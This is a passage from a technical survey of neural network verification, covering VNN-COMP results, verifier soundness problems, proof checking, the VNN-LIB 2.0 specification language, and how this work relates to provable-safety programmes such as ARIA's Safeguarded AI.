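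The α,β-CROWN team credits part of its 2025 performance to Clip-and-Verify, which cuts off the part of a case where the bound already proves the property and then tightens the bounds for the remainder. This adds to ordinary branch and bound, which keeps or discards each case as a whole.

The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(2x), shows why this helps. The aim was to prove y ≤ 0.25 for x from −1 to 1, and CROWN's bound was

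y ≤ 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x.

No single α was enough for the whole range. But α = 0 proves the property wherever x ≤ −0.5, and α = 1 proves it wherever x ≥ 0.5, so only the middle is left. With x between −0.5 and 0.5, the straight line above the first ReLU is lower, and the bound becomes

y ≤ 0.25 + (0.5 − α)x.

Setting α = 0.5 now finishes the proof without any splits. The team says that clipping cut both the problem size and the running time by over 50% on one family of real problems, the stability of neural controllers. Kaulen and colleagues report this figure in the team's own words.

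When a verifier has to split, it must choose a neuron, and a bad choice near the start repeats work in every case below it. α,β-CROWN's usual rule tries a split on each of several promising neurons and compares the results. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look two splits ahead instead. This takes a lot of computation, so they do it only near the top of the search, where a good choice saves the most work.

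In Marabou, they score a trial split by how many other ReLUs it settles. If it settles a of them in one case and b in the other, the score is

ab / (a + b + 1).

A split that settles nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that settles five in each scores about 2.3. The formula scores balanced splits higher because a lopsided split leaves one case almost as hard as the original problem. The trials can also show that some neurons never need splitting, since a neuron that is active in both cases of a trial split is active everywhere. Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou and α,β-CROWN and report solving up to 57% more instances.

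### Whether "proved" means proved

All of this makes verifiers faster but also more complicated, and so more likely to have bugs. Bugs can go unnoticed in the competition, as happened with Marabou in 2023. Two recent benchmarks make bugs easier to catch by using questions whose answers are known in advance.

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark uses the translation from *Reluplex* that turns a 3-SAT problem into a network. Manino generated 100 random formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and encoded each as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs, and it gave no wrong answers.

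SobolBox reported 33 false proofs on SAT ReLU and ended with −4,850 points. Its author, Sarthak Das, does not claim that it is sound. The tool samples the network, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports "proved" if it finds no counterexample, so its proofs are informed guesses.

Every instance in SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, has a counterexample, so any proof a tool reports is wrong. The designers hid some of the counterexamples from the usual search methods. In 2025 NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples on all 50 instances, though it is hard to know how much weight to give that, since its own team made the benchmark.

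Those 30 false proofs earned full points in the official ranking because of rounding. A computer's sum depends slightly on the order of addition. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors add in different orders, so an input can break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2025 the organisers noticed for the first time that some counterexamples failed on their own hardware. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance, which decided the ranking, and one that accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth.

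| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Where the extra ones arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

(The counts also include counterexamples that were missing or invalid.)

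The CIFAR-100 result is the strangest. With no tolerance, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 200 instances, so both tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 of them. NNV's mode for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, may explain this. NNV won the benchmark and lowered α,β-CROWN's score there to 67.9. With the tolerance, NNV's score on CIFAR-100 falls to zero and α,β-CROWN has a perfect 1,600 overall.

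A tolerance may not be right either, because it can count a near miss as a counterexample and so penalise a tool for a correct proof. For 2026 the organisers chose a compromise. A counterexample's input must now meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore still earn points for contradictory answers, which the rules now explicitly allow.

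### Proofs that another program can check

Benchmarks with known answers can expose an unsound verifier, but they can't show that a verifier is sound or that a particular proof is right. Engineers can check a particular proof if the verifier supports proof production, which means it outputs its reasoning in a form that a much smaller program can check. At FoMLAS in 2022, Isac presented an extension of Marabou that does this.

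For the small network above, call the two ReLU outputs r₁ and r₂. A counterexample would need y ≥ 0.25, and the last layer of the network requires

y − r₁ + 0.5r₂ = 0.

If x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active, so r₁ − x = 0 and r₂ − 2x = 0. Adding the first equation and −0.5 times the second to the equation above leaves y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.25. If x ≤ 0, then r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0, and the same multipliers again leave y = 0.

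The whole proof is the split at x = 0 and a pair of multipliers for each case. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, then repeats the additions. Because it doesn't need to search, it can be short and can use exact fractions where the verifier had to round. It also doesn't matter who or what wrote the verifier, which is attractive now that a coding agent has produced the second-best one.

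The main drawback is size, because a proof needs an entry for every case and there can be a great many cases. The verifier must also record why each bound holds, which it could otherwise throw away. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) is about making such proofs smaller, and a paper at SAIV 2025 combined proof production with abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one. Kaulen and colleagues would like VNN-COMP to require proofs, but call this a longer-term goal.

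Even a checked proof usually describes how the network would behave if it computed with exact real numbers. PyRAT does account for rounding in its bounds, at least on ordinary processors.

### The argument about specification languages

A correct proof can also establish the wrong property. Cordeiro and colleagues, including Katz, Johnson and other leading figures in the field, argue that researchers have put most of their effort into faster algorithms and neglected the languages for stating properties.

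They make four complaints about the first version of VNN-LIB. Local robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but it takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes, and few people will read those closely enough to find a mistake. The format can refer to only one network at a time. It also cannot refer to a dataset, although most robustness properties are about small regions around its examples. Finally, it relies on ONNX files, whose meaning is vague. For example, the ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in a single sentence.

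People have worked around these limits by changing the network. VNN-LIB could not express the LinearizeNN property, which compares the network's output with its input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output. As a result, the verified file is no longer the one that anybody would deploy.

This is a convincing case that the languages are a weak point, but they are probably not the main one. The best verifier still fails to solve more than a third of instances involving small vision transformers, for reasons unrelated to notation. Engineers also have to choose the right properties to require, which a better language can't do for them. Property 2 of ACAS Xu was a bad requirement even though it was perfectly clear.

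Matthew Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 on the field's mailing list, vnn-list, on 14 December 2025. The new version has a precise grammar, a type system and a formal definition of what each query means. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) describe these features in *VNN-LIB 2.0* and have encoded the whole standard in Agda, a program for checking proofs, to make sure it is consistent.

The biggest practical change is that a query can involve several networks, or the same network twice. Suppose that someone wants to prove that a network's output never falls as its input rises from 0 to 1. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the query needs two copies of the network. After a line with the version number, it would be:

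```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X1 float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y1 float32 [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y2 float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X1[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X1[0] X2[0]))
(assert (<= X2[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y1[0] Y2[0]))
```

In the old format, the user first had to merge the two copies into one large network. The merged network did not indicate that its halves were identical, so the verifier could not reuse bounds from one half for the other.

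The word "float32" is also new, and means that the network uses 32-bit rounded numbers. The old format didn't specify this. Roy and colleagues also define a version of the language for real numbers, so users can at least say whether a verifier's proof is about real or rounded numbers. Version 2.0 doesn't make verifiers handle rounding, and it still has no way to refer to a dataset. To refer to one, users need either a higher-level language such as Vehicle or the French platform CAISAR, which can pass one specification to many verifiers.

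Adoption of the new version has been quick. At VNN-COMP 2026, every regular benchmark came in both the old and new versions, and four extended benchmarks, two of them about ACAS Xu, came only in the new one. Tools could read most of the new files and used the old ones when a new file contained something they didn't support. The organisers want to drop the old version in 2027.

ONNX still lacks a precise definition. Roy and colleagues worked around this by listing the information VNN-LIB needs about a network format and leaving those details to be filled in for each version of ONNX, which still has to be done. A working group began writing a precise definition of part of ONNX in 2024, but two years later it had not announced a release date.

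## What the community shares with provable-safety programmes

Nora Ammann, an invited speaker at SAIV 2025, wants mathematical proofs to do much more than VNN-COMP requires. She directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It belongs to a family of research plans called Guaranteed Safe AI, under which powerful AI could act only with mathematical guarantees.

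### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system that could do serious damage, because testers may miss the dangerous cases. They want such systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
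- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least limits the probability that it doesn't

One of their examples is DNA synthesis. The world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. For any sequence, the system would have to show that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

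The competition's task is much narrower.

| | VNN-COMP | Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | one trained network | an AI system with its hardware and software, or just its outputs |
| Model of the world | usually none | a model of every effect that matters for safety |
| Property | limits on the outputs for a set of inputs | limits on harmful outcomes |
| Scale | up to 138 million parameters | any AI system, including ones more intelligent than people |

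The biggest difference is the world model. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier can only prove properties that relate inputs to outputs, while safety usually depends on outcomes. For example, proving Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires only the network, but proving that the two aircraft miss each other would also require equations of motion. The narrower kind of property has the advantage of holding however the aircraft behave.

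The 2024 paper has only one paragraph on the literature about verifying neural networks. That paragraph mentions algorithms for proving that a network, possibly of a restricted type, meets a specification, and recommends a textbook by Aws Albarghouthi, a FoMLAS organiser in 2021. It doesn't discuss how large a network these algorithms can handle. Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a simplified version of a network, or replacing the network with ordinary software.

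### People and money

Some people belong to both communities. The paper has 17 authors, including Ammann, Clark Barrett and Christian Szegedy. Barrett co-wrote *Reluplex*, and Szegedy's discovery about images that mislead neural networks drew many researchers to local robustness.

ARIA also funds people from the verification workshops. *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on theory. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, who chaired SAIV in 2024 and 2025, leads one on "supermartingale certificates", a method for limiting the probability of failure. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who helped develop the Vehicle language, co-leads another on a logic for verified machine learning. Stefano Gogioso of Hashberg Ltd led a project, now closed, on verifying neural networks with faster tensor contraction (multiplying and summing large arrays of numbers).

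Gogioso's project is the only one with neural network verification in its title. Many of the others are about category theory, probability or programming languages, so network verification is a small part of what ARIA supports.

### Neural certificates

The clearest example of a technique the two communities share is the neural certificate, a learned function that proves a system is safe or stable if the function is verified to meet certain conditions. Giacobbe's supermartingales, quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their current value, are one kind.

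Suppose a system moves from state to state, partly at random, and a function V gives each state a number so that:

- V ≥ 0 everywhere
- V ≤ 1 on every starting state
- V ≥ 100 on every unsafe state
- from any state that isn't unsafe, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than V is now

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%. To see why, imagine that the system freezes as soon as it enters an unsafe state. This doesn't affect whether it gets there, and the expected value of V still never rises, so it is at most 1 after any number of steps t. Let pₜ be the probability that the system has reached an unsafe state by then. In those cases it is frozen where V ≥ 100, and in all other cases V ≥ 0. Therefore

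100 pₜ ≤ (expected value of V after t steps) ≤ 1,

and pₜ ≤ 0.01. Because the same limit applies for every t, it also applies to the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

As an example, take a cart that starts seven metres from a cliff, with unlimited room behind it. Every second, a gust pushes it one metre towards the edge with probability 1/3. Otherwise, its controller moves it one metre away. If the cart is n metres closer to the edge than where it started, let V = 2ⁿ. V is 1 at the start and 2⁷ = 128 at the edge, and its expected next value is

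(1/3)(2V) + (2/3)(V/2) = V.

All the conditions hold. V is 128 at the edge, so by the same argument the chance of going over is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose the proof's model of the wind was wrong, and the probability of a gust is really 0.4. The proof's reasoning is still sound, but it no longer applies because the expected value of V rises by 10% every second. The chance of the cart going over is (0.4/0.6)⁷, or about 5.9%. If the probability of a gust is 0.5, the cart is certain to go over eventually.

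V is easy to find by hand for a cart, but not for a power grid with a neural controller. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes training a network to be V in such cases. AI does the difficult search for a certificate, and a small trusted program checks the result. The check is essential because training only encourages the conditions to hold at the states the network has seen, and a guarantee needs them to hold at every state. Checking every state is a neural network verification problem, made harder by the need to calculate or bound an average over random events.

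### Checking a certificate over the whole state space

VNN-COMP has a benchmark of this kind, cersyve, although its systems have no randomness. It comes from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Changliu Liu, who co-founded the competition, co-wrote the paper.

They studied nine control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and steering a robot dog around an obstacle. In each task, a function h defines which states are acceptable: those with h(x) ≤ 0. If the system is in state x, its controller takes it to state f(x) in the next step. A network V marks out a region, the states with V(x) ≤ 0, and the verifier has to prove for every state x that

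- if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0

The first condition means that every state in the region is acceptable, and the second means that the system never leaves the region. A system that starts there is therefore safe for ever, even though the verifier checks only a single step.

For the second condition, Yang and colleagues join V and f into one network with two outputs, V(x) and V(f(x)). A counterexample is a state where the first output is at most 0 and the second is above 0. The verifier has to search the entire state space, whereas local robustness only concerns a small region around one input. This is feasible because each state consists of only two to six numbers and the networks are small. The robot arm has the largest state, made up of the angles and speeds of three joints. V has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and so does f where the researchers had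 to learn it.

When the verifier finds a counterexample, training continues with that state added to the data. The robot arm needed 15 attempts. The final proofs took between half a second and about five minutes on a desktop processor. Training can also remove counterexamples by shrinking the region, which makes the certificate less useful. The verified region covers an estimated 96% of the truly safe states for the pendulum, but only 40% for the robot arm.

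The robot dog example shows why verification is worthwhile. Another team had already used an unverified function of this kind on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this function classed as safe, but from which the dog got too close to the obstacle. Their own verified function did not class that state as safe.

However, the f in their proof is a network trained on data about how the dog moves, so the proof is about the modelled dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that learned dynamics differ from those of real robots. As with the cart, a certificate that is correct for the model could fail to hold for the real machine.

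A verified region can also make an untrusted controller safer. Before each action, a filter checks whether the next state would still be in the region, and if not, a backup controller takes over. The original Safeguarded AI plan proposed a similar idea at a far larger scale, with a "gatekeeper" that powerful AI would have to act through.

### The dispute over provable safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have made some of the strongest claims for provable safety. In a 2023 proposal, which Dalrymple and colleagues count as a form of Guaranteed Safe AI, they argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They would build larger systems from simple hardware, such as sensors and memory, that provably meets its specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark adds that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as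 selling drugs without them already is. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

One objection is that neural network verifiers are far from being able to verify frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. The supporters' best reply is that nobody has to verify the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proof about its output, such as a plan or a program, even if the model remains a black box.

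Tegmark describes another way to avoid the problem. An automated system worked out the algorithm used by a network that had learned to add numbers, and wrote it as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and most of what a language model does lacks an exact definition like that of addition. Checking outputs is more promising because the size of the model no longer matters, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the specification and the world model.

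Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification, since "harm" has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point in which every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 and every situation has a "default" utility. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient at 0.4, and another would have left the patient at 0.7. The treatment was harmful if the default is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3. People would still have to agree on these numbers, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying the definition to a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

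Advocates of provable safety argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that many useful specifications don't mention harm at all, such as a requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. This argument is strong for narrow projects but weaker for a general assistant, whose advice can do harm in ways that no one listed beforehand.

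Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone is not decisive, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and verifiers still settle many practical cases.

The most serious objection is that a proof about a model may not hold in the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in the computer system that helped it land. Their proofs covered the logic of the design, but not the descent or a defective transistor. Biology is harder still, because proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois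 simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, which was about the limit at the time.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers. One is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This makes the uncertainty explicit, but it requires a very small ε. With ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, the guarantee is only 37%. To get 99% over the same number of steps, ε must be about one in 100,000, and someone has to justify that figure with evidence from outside the proof.

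They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an AI needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a safety proof needs one that covers every relevant effect of everything the AI might do. Their stronger argument is that all safety methods rely on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then challenge those assumptions, and engineers can monitor whether they still hold while the system is running.

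Critics also note that nobody has proofs of real-world safety even for today's drones, although such proofs would be very valuable. Supporters answer that AI will soon make proofs much easier to produce, and that stronger attackers will make them more necessary. AI is already making proofs about software easier to produce. But easier proofs help mainly with the verifier, and someone still has to find out how the virus or the wind behaves.

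### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The funding included £18 million for a team to develop the necessary machine-learning capabilities.

ARIA cancelled that part in 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of these capabilities anyway. He had thought he would more likely than not select none of the applicants.

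In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs, and let people check what the agents have assumed. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

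This retreats from the original political goal, but the new goal is far more achievable. A firewall is software, so its designers can specify much of what it must do without a model of human biology or a definition of harm. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

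### Proofs about software that AI writes

Proofs about AI-written software differ from proofs about neural networks, which require analysing the trained weights. When an AI writes a program and a proof, the proof is about the program, so nobody has to analyse the AI's weights. If the AI makes a mistake in the proof, the checker rejects it. Marabou's proof production works the same way, with the solver producing a proof and a separate checker checking it.

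Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes the verified translation of material between two proof-checking languages, Rocq and Lean. People define once how to generate the specifications for this kind of task, and machines check every translation, so the human work doesn't grow with the amount of code. Theorem Labs reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification.

Proofs about software have limits. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error, for example, doesn't show that the program does everything its users want, or guarantee what the AI that wrote it will do in its next task.

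The two kinds of proof would both be relevant to a system that contains ordinary code and a neural network. Ammann hopes to move on from cybersecurity to areas such as energy and transport, where a certified system might combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup. If the main controller is a network and the monitor can always hand over to the backup in time, engineers may only have to verify the monitor and the backup. If the monitor relies on a neural certificate, they will also need a network verifier that can handle many more than six dimensions.
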